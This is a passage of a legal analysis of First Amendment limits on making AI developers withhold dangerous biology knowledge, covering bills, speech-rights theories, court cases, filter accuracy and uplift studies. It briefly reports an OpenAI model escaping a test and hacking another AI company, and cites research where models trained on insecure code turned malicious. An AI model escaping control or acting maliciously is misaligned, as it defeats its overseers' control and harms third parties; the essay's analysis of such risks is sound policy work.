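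Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a different bill in the House on July 23. It would require developers of the most powerful models to include a way to shut them down, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or other limits in certain emergencies. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The sponsors were responding to models that escape human control. That same month, an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and hacked another AI company, Roll Call reported.

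It is less clear whether officials could use the House bill against a model that helps a user with a pathogen, because a model that does what the user asked has not escaped anyone's control. That would depend on how the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined an emergency. If the agency included biological threats, the power to limit a model might let the department turn off biology answers and leave the rest of the service running.

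Anthropic has written its own bill, which it circulated confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on October 16. The government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). The Senate proposal would instead let officials act first and leave the company to sue. Anthropic's approach would protect developers from a mistaken or vindictive order, but it would also make the power hard to use against biological risk, because a model can be capable of helping an attacker for months before anyone knows of an attack. Critics objected, among other things, that the people who test models would need no licence. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage overriding some state laws.

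Other Democrats have proposed making developers pay for harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for victims to sue, and a separate plan by the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee to address catastrophic risks. The threat of lawsuits might lead a cautious company to filter out more biological information than any official would have demanded.

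The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

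## Whether the output of an AI system is protected speech

If Congress gave officials power over the output of AI models, someone would challenge it under the First Amendment. A court would first have to decide whether that output is protected speech and, if so, who holds the right. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) describes a lively, unresolved debate among scholars. The right could belong to the person who reads the output, the company that built the model, the user who writes with it, or the model itself.

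### The reader

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues that readers have the best claim to First Amendment protection for AI output. An AI program has no constitutional rights, but neither does a foreign government or a dead author, and Americans may still read what they wrote. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court found that the law burdened the addressee's rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign publisher had any.

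Volokh and colleagues apply this to a state law that restricts what AI programs write about abortion or climate change. Such a law would keep voters from seeing arguments they might find persuasive even though no person wrote them.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, adds a 1959 case about a Los Angeles bookseller convicted of possessing an obscene book under a city ordinance that did not require proof that he knew its contents. The Court reasoned that such a law would lead booksellers to stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold concludes that the government cannot get around readers' rights by regulating the developer instead. The comparison suits biology well, because a developer facing penalties for dangerous answers would probably refuse many harmless questions too.

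Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, accepts that readers have an interest in receiving speech but considers it weak when the speaker has no rights. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors challenged the government's refusal to admit Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist they had invited to speak. The Court upheld the refusal because the government had given a legitimate reason. The Court gave much stronger protection in a 1945 case to the words of a foreign union organiser who already lived in the United States and therefore had speech rights of his own. Salib also cites a 1974 ruling that let California stop journalists from choosing which prisoners to interview face to face.

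*Lamont* is a closer analogy for restricting a chatbot than these cases, which concerned control of the border and order in prisons, where courts usually defer to officials. Americans could also still read Mandel's books. In *Lamont*, the Court expressly relied on the addressee's First Amendment rights. Salib reads the case as being about forcing people to identify themselves as readers of communist material, but that was only part of the problem.

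The readers' claim also has a gap, because people wrote the *Peking Review* and the Supreme Court has never recognised a right to receive text that no person composed. Sunstein calls the question unanswered but argues that the government still may not use restrictions on AI to favour one side of a debate.

### Does speech need someone who meant it?

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that words count as speech only if a human meant to convey something by them. If someone accidentally spills paint on a sheet of paper, a police officer can throw the paper away without affecting anyone's freedom of speech. A portrait in the same paint is different because the painter intended it. A visitor may find deep meaning in the shape of a rock in a park, but the city can still remove the rock.

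In their view, a model's text is like the rock. The model calculates the likely next piece of a word and intends nothing, so the reader supplies all the meaning. Because the text is not speech, readers have no First Amendment right to receive it. The First Amendment would still protect a person who quoted the text, just as it protected students who wore black armbands to protest the Vietnam War, although it does not protect black cloth itself.

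The comparison with a rock is weak because nobody made the rock to answer questions. As Volokh and colleagues point out, developers design models to produce text that people can understand. Atkinson and colleagues also note that no binding American precedent protects something made without significant, intentional human involvement. The law is therefore unsettled, but the lack of precedent proves little, since until recently almost nothing except people could write. Their supporting claim that generative AI cannot make significant innovations is no longer true, though a model could make a discovery without intending to tell anyone about it.

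Despite their argument, they would still have courts apply a weak form of intermediate scrutiny, because a restriction on AI output may affect what people later say. Salib also wants some review, and thinks lawmakers should have "significant, but not limitless, discretion". These critics would therefore still require the government to justify a restriction, and they differ from Volokh and Barthold mainly over how strong that justification must be.

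### The developer

Companies have speech rights, and a developer shapes its model's answers by choosing training data and rewarding some kinds of reply over others. Volokh and colleagues compare this to a publisher who sets up a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court described a social media company's choice of which posts to show as protected editing. In 1995, the Court let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group, even though they had admitted almost everyone else and had no single message of their own.

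Barthold also cites an episode from early 2024, when Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. Critics blamed Google for the views they saw in the pictures, and the company changed the system. Barthold takes this as evidence that the public already treats AI output as the result of a company's editorial choices.

Salib replies that a company building a general-purpose model isn't trying to say anything in particular. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a beetle that probably no engineer at OpenAI knew or cared about. Training a model to behave well does not make its sentences the trainer's own. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother has not said that she loves Jennifer, and she may dislike her. Salib thinks the company cannot claim the output as its own speech either,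 because a corporation holds speech rights only on behalf of the people in it, and none of them was speaking.

Developers also weaken their claim to speech protection when they disown what their models write. Atkinson and colleagues cite Google's notice that suggestions from its Gemini model do not represent the company's views. A developer that claimed full speech rights in every answer would find it harder to deny responsibility for a libellous answer.

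Volokh and colleagues concede that this theory "may prove too much", since a company's hiring and spending also influence what it says. The concern applies even more to Barthold's view that a human choice somewhere along the chain is enough for protection, because almost every machine would pass that test.

The developer has a better argument for free-speech protection of the rules it sets for its model than of individual answers. Salib accepts that training a model may be expressive even if the resulting answers are not. A company that decides which biology questions its model will refuse is making a deliberate choice about content. A law that overrode this choice would interfere with the developer much more directly than a lawsuit over one answer nobody foresaw.

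### The user

People also write with AI, and the First Amendment protects tools for speaking. Several appeals courts have recognised a right to film the police in public because the recording lets people tell others what happened. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text a person creates with a language model, even if the model partly distorts what the person meant. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) warns that denying protection would "excise human agency" from a new form of communication.

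Salib answers with an example. Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. The mistake is Betty's, because Amber only asked for a poem. If Amber then walks down the street chanting the poem, she makes its words her own. A chatbot user is usually like Amber before she chants the poem, because the user has asked for the words but not adopted them. The US Copyright Office used similar reasoning in 2023 when it considered whether users count as authors of what AI generates from their prompts.

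The strength of the user's claim depends on the task. A virologist who asks a model to correct the grammar in a draft article is speaking through the model, but a student who asks how a virus enters a cell is trying to learn and has only a reader's claim to the answer. Salib would consider exempting models that merely repeat a user's own words, since this tells the user nothing new. Governments worry most about biology answers that give users knowledge they lack, so the user's right to speak offers little protection for those answers.

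### The model

In 2016 the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued that existing doctrine poses surprisingly few barriers to speech rights for advanced AI. They reasoned that an AI speaker could contribute to public debate, help people find the truth and, if it became sophisticated enough, have a moral interest in its own freedom. Corporations already have rights, so a rights-holder need not be human.

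Salib points out that the first two reasons and the interest in freedom also apply to Belgians, who have no First Amendment rights while they are in Belgium. Animals have none either. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a cat in Georgia that supposedly talked, because a cat is not a person. Courts would also face strange practical problems if AI systems had speech rights, such as whether a copy of a model could bring a case that the original had already lost.

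The model itself has the weakest claim to speech protection under present law. Volokh and colleagues do not argue that models have speech rights. Mark and Scher find no precedent for giving such rights to an individual non-human, though they think courts might reconsider as models advance.

### The Garcia case

The best-known ruling on chatbot output came from a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's developer, Character Technologies. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the defendants compared the chatbot to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected speech.

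On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida refused to dismiss most of the lawsuit. MTSU reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she held that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output. The law firm's title therefore overstates the ruling, which left open whether the output is speech.

Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which she asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful and should be removed. According to Barthold, a federal appeals court and a North Carolina court also relied on that opinion in 2025 social media cases.

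Barthold thinks these judges turned a question into a bad rule. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where each drop of paint would land, but the First Amendment clearly protects his paintings. However, Pollock saw the finished canvas and chose to exhibit it, while a chatbot company normally sends each answer without anyone reading it first.

FIRE, a free-speech organisation, urged Conway in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) to let an appeals court consider the issue at once, arguing that the first rulings on a new technology have a lasting influence. AEI, a think tank, warned that a final decision against protection would deter companies from developing generative AI if other courts followed it. The parties agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so neither Conway nor an appeals court resolved the issue. Conway's order remains a trial judge's preliminary view and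 does not bind other courts.

### xAI, Anthropic and the developer's choices

Two disputes in 2026 tested developers' speech rights more than the status of chatbot answers. The first concerns AB 2013, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued just before the law took effect, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets and force the company to speak. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

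Whether a company has a right not to describe its data is a separate question from whether its model's answers are speech. A victory for xAI would therefore not establish that Californians have a right to those answers. It would matter more for laws that require developers to publish safety plans.

The second dispute is Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its model Claude. In a court brief supporting Anthropic, FIRE, the Cato Institute (a libertarian think tank) and other groups argued that the company expresses its values through Claude's design, so the government cannot punish it for refusing to build a model with different values. This is the more persuasive form of the developer's claim, because Anthropic has written down how it wants Claude to behave and trains the model accordingly.

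The argument still has a weakness, because the government can regulate a car's top speed even if the carmaker limits it out of a belief in safety. Claude differs from a car in that its values appear mostly in what it writes, but the Pentagon also wanted to use Claude in military operations, where it might do more than write. Court rulings so far have not settled the point. Judge Rita Lin's ruling for Anthropic was based on the company's public criticism, which is ordinary human speech, and the appeals court that rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim was not considering anyone's right to read Claude's answers.

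### Weights and training data

Unlike a model's answers, which are in words, its weights are numbers that no one can read as a message. Mark and Scher separate the weights from the programs that engineers write to train a model. Engineers read those programs, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, so the First Amendment probably protects them. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, so Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that only a computer uses. The judges in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case expressed no opinion on object code, because the case concerned source code, although Mark and Scher say that the court declined to protect it.

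Supporters of protection can argue that a model's weights are a compressed copy of the text it learned from. Atkinson and colleagues consider this argument, since a photograph stays protected when saved as a computer file, but reject it because nobody intended the weights to convey anything. Another objection is that anyone can open the file and see the photograph, but most of the original text cannot be recovered from the weights. As with the printable gun files, though, a court might ask why someone released the weights, which would favour a scientist sharing them for study.

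Training data have the best claim to protection, because most of them began as human speech. A virology paper remains speech when a company adds it to a dataset. Tables of measurements may also be speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a Vermont law that restricted the sale of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. An appeals court had compared such records to a commodity like beef jerky in an earlier case about a similar New Hampshire law, but the Supreme Court saw a strong argument that they were speech. It wrote that facts are the starting point for much of the speech that advances human knowledge.

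A ban on publishing pathogen data would face a much stronger objection than a ban on training models with the data, because a training ban would leave scientists free to read and share them. But if the training ban's purpose was to stop a chatbot from explaining the subject, readers could argue that the government was restricting the chatbot's answers by restricting its training data. Barthold makes this argument about any law that dictates what goes into a model.

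### Is a DNA sequence speech?

A DNA sequence can be a string of letters on a page or a molecule in a tube. The government can regulate the molecule as a physical object. Courts do not seem to have decided whether the letters are speech, so any answer has to rely on analogy.

A scientist who publishes the sequence of a virus found in a patient is reporting a fact, which other scientists use to trace an outbreak or design a test. *Sorrell* supports treating the published sequence as speech, even though most people need software to make sense of it. Courts have also protected source code, which few people can read.

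A DNA sequence can even carry a message in the ordinary sense. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a synthetic genome and encoded quotations in its DNA, including a line by James Joyce. That stretch of DNA was expressive because people chose the words and meant others to decode them, while the genes served to keep the bacterium alive.

A sequence from a biological AI model looks more like those genes. These models learn patterns from existing DNA or proteins and propose new ones. In 2025 researchers used one to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Users usually want a molecule that does something, and judge the sequence by whether it works. No person composed it, and often nobody can explain why it works. The argument that nobody intended to express anything is therefore much more convincing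 here than for a chatbot's essay.

The reader still has a claim, however. A biologist might compare a thousand proposed sequences to learn which parts of a protein matter, without making any of them. The biologist is then using the sequences as information, much like data from an experiment. The reader loses this claim only if the model sends its sequence directly to a DNA synthesis machine, as a gun file is sent to a 3D printer.

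A court could reasonably treat the same DNA sequence as speech in a journal and as part of a manufacturing process in an automated laboratory. Lawmakers could defend a rule on ordering or making the DNA more easily than a rule against showing the sequence to a scientist. A rule against a chatbot explaining in English what the sequence does would be even harder to defend.

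## How a duty to withhold biological knowledge would fare under the First Amendment

Suppose courts agree that AI output has some First Amendment protection, and Congress wants to stop AI systems from teaching people how to make dangerous pathogens. Congress could write the law in four ways. An answer ban would forbid public AI systems to answer questions on listed subjects, such as how to make certain viruses more contagious. A training ban would forbid developers to train general-purpose models on defined kinds of pathogen data. A release licence would require developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model, and officials would refuse if the model gave too much help in a biology safety test. A contract condition would let federal agencies buy AI only from developers that block answers on the listed subjects.

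These versions all address the same danger, but courts would probably treat them differently.

| Version | Content-based? | Prior restraint? | Likely test | What the government would need to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer ban | Yes | Not if it only penalises answers afterwards | Strict scrutiny | AI answers add real danger, and no narrower rule would work |
| Training ban | Probably, if the aim is to limit what models explain | Probably not | Unsettled | Leaving out the data makes models less dangerous |
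| Release licence | Yes, if the test scores answers | Yes | Strict scrutiny, plus procedural safeguards | The same as for an answer ban, for each model it refuses |
| Contract condition | Yes, but the government is the customer | No | Lenient for government accounts, much stricter if it covers the public version | A connection to what the agency needs |

### What makes a law content-based

The Supreme Court explained in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that a law can be content-based in its wording or in its purpose. A law is content-based in its wording if it singles out speech because of its subject, message or function. Courts also treat a neutrally worded law as content-based when the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech communicates.

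The case concerned a 2024 law that effectively banned TikTok, which had more than 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Congress wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, a concern that did not depend on what the videos said, and TikTok could not have avoided the law by showing different videos.

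A developer could avoid violating the ban on answers by changing its model's answers, as Congress would want. Neutral wording would not help much. A law requiring a government-approved filter on every large model, without mentioning biology, would still be content-based if Congress defended it by pointing to what users might learn.

The government also defended the TikTok law on the ground that China might secretly influence what users saw. TikTok argued that this reason concerned content and therefore required strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court did not decide that question because it found that Congress would have passed the law over data concerns alone. Congress could try to find a similarly content-neutral reason for regulating AI, such as preventing foreign spies from stealing model weights. That reason would justify a computer security rule, but not a ban on answering a student's question.

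### Is answering a biology question conduct?

Mark and Scher argue that stopping a model from producing bioweapon instructions is "more akin to banning conduct than banning speech". They contrast this with how DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, refuses to criticise the Communist Party or discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. In their view, a safety test is meant to prevent users from causing a catastrophe, not to control opinions.

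This argument dates from September 2025, and the Supreme Court has since made it harder to sustain. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who only talked with her clients, challenged a state law against "conversion therapy" for minors, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts held that Colorado was regulating professional conduct and upheld the law under the most lenient test.

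On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "the First Amendment is no word game", and that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it treatment. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a stricter test. NetChoice, a technology trade group, thinks the ruling ends the "conduct, not speech" defence that states often use for laws on online speech.

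After this ruling, Congress could not turn an explanation of how a virus spreads into conduct by calling it "biological assistance". The Supreme Court still allowed laws that restrict speech closely tied to a crime, such as an offer to sell illegal goods. This exception might cover an answer to a user who has announced an attack, but it would not cover an answer to an anonymous student. The Court also allowed laws that restrict conduct regardless of its message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires can stop a protester from burning a flag.

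Mark and Scher's argument is stronger for AI agents that act without anyone reading their output. If an agent orders DNA or runs laboratory equipment, the government can regulate the order or the experiment.

The rest of Mark and Scher's case does not depend on treating answers as conduct. They accept that bioweapon instructions would still be speech, and that screening text for biological threats is probably content-based. They therefore expect that a developer could force the government to meet strict scrutiny, and argue that the government could meet it.

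### Could the government get an easier test?

Colorado's conversion therapy law discriminated by viewpoint, which is the most suspect form of content-based regulation. It let a counsellor help a gay teenager accept being gay but not help the teenager try to change. By contrast, a duty to withhold biological knowledge would block the same laboratory instructions whether the user supported or opposed risky virus research.

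Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately in *Chiles* that a content-based law without this bias would raise a "different and more difficult question". She noted that the Court has sometimes relaxed its review when there was no realistic danger that officials were suppressing ideas. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, would have applied a lenient test to treatment by licensed health professionals. So the government might persuade these three justices to review an answer ban less strictly, but it would need five.

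Congress could improve the ban's chances of surviving a First Amendment challenge by exempting opinions and policy discussion. If the ban also covered discussion of whether a pandemic began in a laboratory, a challenger could argue that officials were protecting themselves from criticism.

The government could also ask the Supreme Court to treat dangerous biological instructions as unprotected speech, like fraud and defamation, but this would probably fail. The Court requires persuasive evidence of a long tradition of restricting such speech, and it will not combine several older traditions to create a new exception. Colorado cited the licensing of health professionals, but no state had a licensing law for counsellors until 1976. The first statute making nuclear information secret dates only from 1946 and concerns a different science, and no appeals court ruled on the 1979 injunction against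 *The Progressive*.

### What the terrorism case adds

The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Humanitarian Law Project, an American organisation, wanted to teach two armed groups, one Kurdish and one Sri Lankan, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The State Department had designated both groups as terrorist organisations, so the training would have been illegal "material support". The Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three, even for peaceful advice, and called fighting terrorism "an urgent objective of the highest order".

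In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court described *Holder* as a strict-scrutiny case. That makes the law against material support one of the few content-based restrictions to survive the test.

Mark and Scher rightly conclude from *Holder* that preventing AI-assisted biological weapons would count as a compelling interest, and that the government would not have to prove an attack was imminent. This is a lower standard than the one for stopping a newspaper from publishing, which requires direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

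They also compare releasing a dangerous open model to supporting terrorists, because the model could give a violent group skills it would otherwise lack. This comparison is weak. The law in *Holder* covered only help given to named groups or coordinated with them. The Court said it was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be valid, even if the speech benefited terrorists. A developer that releases a model to everyone has not coordinated with any terrorist group, and almost all its users are law-abiding. *Holder* helps the government prove that its goal is important, but not that an answer ban is narrow enough.

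Judges also disagree about how much proof to demand. In *Holder* and *TikTok*, the Court gave weight to the government's "informed judgment" about threats that are hard to measure. But in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children because the state's studies showed at most a correlation between games and aggression. The government would rely on *Holder* and a developer on the video game case.

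A court could reasonably use both approaches. Intelligence agencies know more than judges about whether terrorists want pathogens, so judges should give the agencies' views considerable weight. Judges have less reason to defer on how much a chatbot helps a beginner, because researchers can test that openly.

### How many lawful questions would a filter block?

Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored. Mark and Scher stress that it need not be "perfectly tailored", quoting a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court let Florida bar judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign donations. They suggest that lawmakers base safety tests on the risk categories that OpenAI and Anthropic already use. But companies, unlike Congress, are free to block many harmless questions.

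Dangerous questions are rare, so even a filter that sounds accurate can block mostly lawful ones. To use invented numbers, if users asked 10 million biology questions and 100 were hazardous, a filter that caught 99% of the hazardous questions and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop 99 hazardous questions and about 100,000 lawful ones. Only about one in a thousand blocked questions would be hazardous.

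Suppose Congress narrows the ban to detailed instructions for making a few listed viruses more dangerous. The narrower filter blocks 90 hazardous questions and about 1,000 lawful ones, or 0.01% of the rest. Congress might also exempt verified researchers from the filter. Suppose they asked 800 of the blocked lawful questions and 5 of the blocked hazardous ones.

| Invented example | Hazardous questions blocked | Hazardous questions answered | Lawful questions blocked | Lawful questions blocked for each hazardous one |
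|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter | 99 | 1 | About 100,000 | About 1,010 |
| Narrow filter | 90 | 10 | About 1,000 | About 11 |
| Narrow filter with verified access | 85 | 15 | About 200 | About 2 |

A judge would probably ask what the broad filter achieves that the narrow one does not. The broad filter stops nine more hazardous questions and blocks about 99,000 more lawful ones, or about 11,000 lawful questions for each hazardous one. The government would have to show that answers to those nine questions were dangerous enough to justify blocking the lawful ones, and that no better filter was available. Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to narrow its own biology filter would help a challenger argue that a less restrictive filter is practical.

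In 2004, a federal court in Pennsylvania struck down a state law that required internet providers to block websites containing child sexual abuse material. The material had no constitutional protection, but the providers used methods that also blocked more than a million innocent websites when they tried to block fewer than 400 illegal ones.

The government could reply that these questions are not equally important. A student blocked by the filter can consult a textbook, while a single dangerous answer might help someone start an epidemic. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how much the answer would have helped. It also assumes that people who ask hazardous questions are dangerous, when many may be vaccine researchers. An attacker can also reword a question until the filter misses it, so a filter that catches 99% of hazardous questions may stop far fewer than 99% of attackers.

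Congress could reduce the burden by letting developers send a blocked question to a less capable model, as Anthropic does, instead of refusing to answer. It could also exempt information that the public can already find in much the same form, as California's SB 53 does. This exemption would narrow the law considerably, but it would be hard to automate because the filter would have to judge what is already public.

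Even a carefully written law might fail strict scrutiny. In a 2025 case about pornography websites, the Supreme Court wrote that the test works only if laws almost never survive it.

### Would checking users' identities help?

*Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that requires certain commercial websites with sexual content to verify that visitors are adults. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. The Court reasoned that states may keep children from material that is obscene for minors, so they may also require proof of age. Because it saw the burden on adults as incidental, it applied intermediate scrutiny.

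A government lawyer could argue that courts should apply the same test to a check on who may receive advanced virology answers. But *Paxton* depended on children having no right to the material. No comparable group exists for virology, because a teenager or an amateur has the same right to read a virology paper as a professor. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* criticises the ruling for introducing a category of "partially protected speech". If courts extended that category to science, the government could require identification for much more than pornography, but the decision does not require courts to do so.

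An identity check also works less well for biology than for age limits, because a university email address does not prove that someone is harmless the way a driving licence proves that someone is 18. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. That scientist would have passed any reasonable check.

Verified access could still help the law survive strict scrutiny by reducing the number of lawful users it affects. But if officials could decide case by case who counted as a legitimate researcher, they could favour large institutions or exclude critics. Published criteria, a quick appeal and a route to access for students and journalists would make the law easier to defend.

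The possibility of verified access would also make a complete ban harder to defend. If Congress blocked everyone from the information, a university could point out that checking identities would have protected the public almost as well while letting its scientists work.

### "It is already in the library"

Critics of an answer ban can argue that it achieves little because the same facts are in journals and textbooks. They could add that restricting chatbots but not libraries is inconsistent, which might suggest that Congress does not believe the information is dangerous. The Supreme Court said in *TikTok* that the government need not address every part of a problem at once, but it should have a good reason for singling out one source.

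The reason for such a duty would be that a model does more than store facts. It can select the few relevant papers from thousands, help a user find out why an experiment failed, and adapt instructions to the user's skills and equipment. Judge Robert Warren accepted part of this reasoning in the *Progressive* case, when he gave weight to the skill needed to find and combine public facts. Researchers can measure how much a chatbot's help benefits its users.

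*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which beginners worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with ordinary internet access got about 5% right, and those who could also use language models got more than 17% right. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. Beginners with models often scored close to or above human experts. The two groups scored about the same only on a test of long written answers about virology.

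*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of how much language models help beginners with complex work in a real laboratory. The trial mainly measured whether participants could complete a series of tasks that imitated reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from a copy of its genetic material. Access to models did not improve the completion rate, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could not rule out a benefit. Models did help participants grow cells in less time and with fewer attempts.

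Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The researchers suggest that video is better for showing manual skills, such as keeping samples sterile or seeing whether cells are healthy. They add that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

A developer could use the laboratory trial to argue that the danger is unproven and that Congress should explain why it restricted chatbots but not YouTube. The government could reply that the computer experiment shows a large gain in the skills needed to plan the work, and that the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025. Models have improved greatly since then. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, released in June 2026, indicated that it could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon.

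On this evidence, the government would have a good case that models help beginners with some biological tasks, but a weaker case that models help them make a working weapon. The government would need trials of current models with people of different skill levels. Beginners may be the wrong group to study, since a trained biologist is better able to judge an answer and act on it. Congress could also require new tests every year, so that the ban did not rest on results from models no longer in use.

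### A ban on training data

A ban on training models on the data looks less like censorship than a ban on answering questions does, because scientists could still publish and read the data. The training ban is also probably not a prior restraint, because it does not forbid any particular communication in advance.

It is less clear whether training a model counts as expression. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court said it had no clear framework for laws that regulate a non-expressive activity but heavily burden people's speech. It assumed that the First Amendment applied but still upheld the law. A court could likewise assume that the First Amendment applies to training and still uphold a restriction on it.

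The level of scrutiny would then depend on Congress's purpose. If Congress wanted to keep chatbots from explaining how viruses spread, it could not justify the ban without referring to the content of their answers, so strict scrutiny would probably apply. If it wanted to stop specialised models from designing working viruses, it could argue that it was regulating a technical ability, and intermediate scrutiny would be more likely.

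The wording of the duty would matter too. A developer could not be sure what a ban on "dangerous biological information" covered. A ban on specified measurements from experiments with listed viruses would be much clearer, and proposals to sort pathogen data into tiers could supply a definition of that kind.

The government would have to prove that leaving out the data makes a model less capable of dangerous tasks. It could train two similar models, one with the data and one without, and compare them on those tasks. It would also have to show that a user could not restore the lost ability by connecting the model to a search engine or retraining it on published papers. If the ban also made models much worse at vaccine research, a developer could argue that a filter would do less damage.

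### A licence before release

A release licence is a prior restraint because the developer may not publish the model until an official approves it. Mark and Scher compare it with the approvals that aircraft, new drugs and nuclear reactors need. But officials inspect an aircraft to find out whether it will crash, whereas a safety test that scores a model's answers about viruses is a judgement about their content.

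The main rules for licensing speech come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman ran a cinema in Baltimore and showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland prosecuted him, though it admitted that the censors would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because someone who disagreed with the censors might have to wait too long for a judge's ruling.

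Under *Freedman*, a censor must either issue a licence within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop the film. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film, and the court must decide promptly. Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker. The Court does not require all the *Freedman* safeguards for content-neutral permits, and in 2002 it upheld Chicago's permits for large events in parks without them.

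For a release licence, Congress could set a score on a published safety test and give the agency 30 days to decide. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. If the agency objected, it would have to sue and prove the model was too dangerous. Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government must persuade a court before blocking a model, is closer to this arrangement than the Senate proposal, which would leave the developer to sue.

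AI makes the timetable hard to meet. A censor can watch a film in an evening, but a model can give unlimited answers, and laboratory trials with beginners take weeks or months. Congress could allow more time for models with open weights, because nobody can recall them after release. The developer of a hosted model could release it with biology answers switched off while the tests continued.

Mark and Scher think courts will probably allow a licensing system with these safeguards. The safeguards are necessary, but they are not enough to make a refusal lawful. In Maryland, the censors could permanently ban only legally obscene films, which the First Amendment does not protect. An agency that refused to license a model because of its biology answers would also have to show that Congress could validly ban those answers. Licensing would therefore raise all the problems of banning the answers,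 and would also cause delay.

A licensing requirement could also restrict much more speech than a ban on certain answers. If the agency refuses to license a model because it failed a biology test, the public also loses access to the model's poems, translations and tax advice. The agency could instead approve the model on condition that the developer filters certain answers. That would restrict less speech, but the licence would then ban that developer from providing those answers.

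Mark and Scher acknowledge that retraining a model to pass the test can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They cite research in which models trained to write insecure code became malicious in other conversations. A developer could argue that a compulsory safety test would change lawful answers in ways nobody can predict. A separate filter largely avoids this problem, which gives Congress a reason to let developers choose how to meet the standard.

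### A condition in federal contracts

The contract condition would be the easiest version to defend if it covered only the systems that agencies use. A government that buys a chatbot for tax officials may choose one that does not discuss virology, just as it may choose which books to buy for a training course. The agency would have to show little more than that the condition is connected to its work.

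Under the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling on HIV funding, the condition would be much harder to defend if it applied to every version the developer sells. A court would probably ask whether Congress could have imposed the filter directly, and the government would again need the same evidence it would need to defend an answer ban.

Contractors also have some protection against being punished for their opinions. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed a Kansas rubbish haulier to sue county officials who had ended his contract, allegedly because he had criticised them. An agency could therefore reject a model because its biology filter did not meet the agency's specification, but not because the developer had campaigned against the filter in Congress.

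## What European, British and Chinese law can require

The First Amendment does not bind foreign governments, and an American developer that offers a model abroad must follow local law. European Union law already requires developers to reduce the risk that their models help someone make a biological weapon, but lets them decide how. British law punishes people for collecting or sharing certain dangerous information. Chinese regulators can make a company stop its model from generating prohibited content, but their binding rules for AI services barely address biology.

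### The European duty to reduce risk

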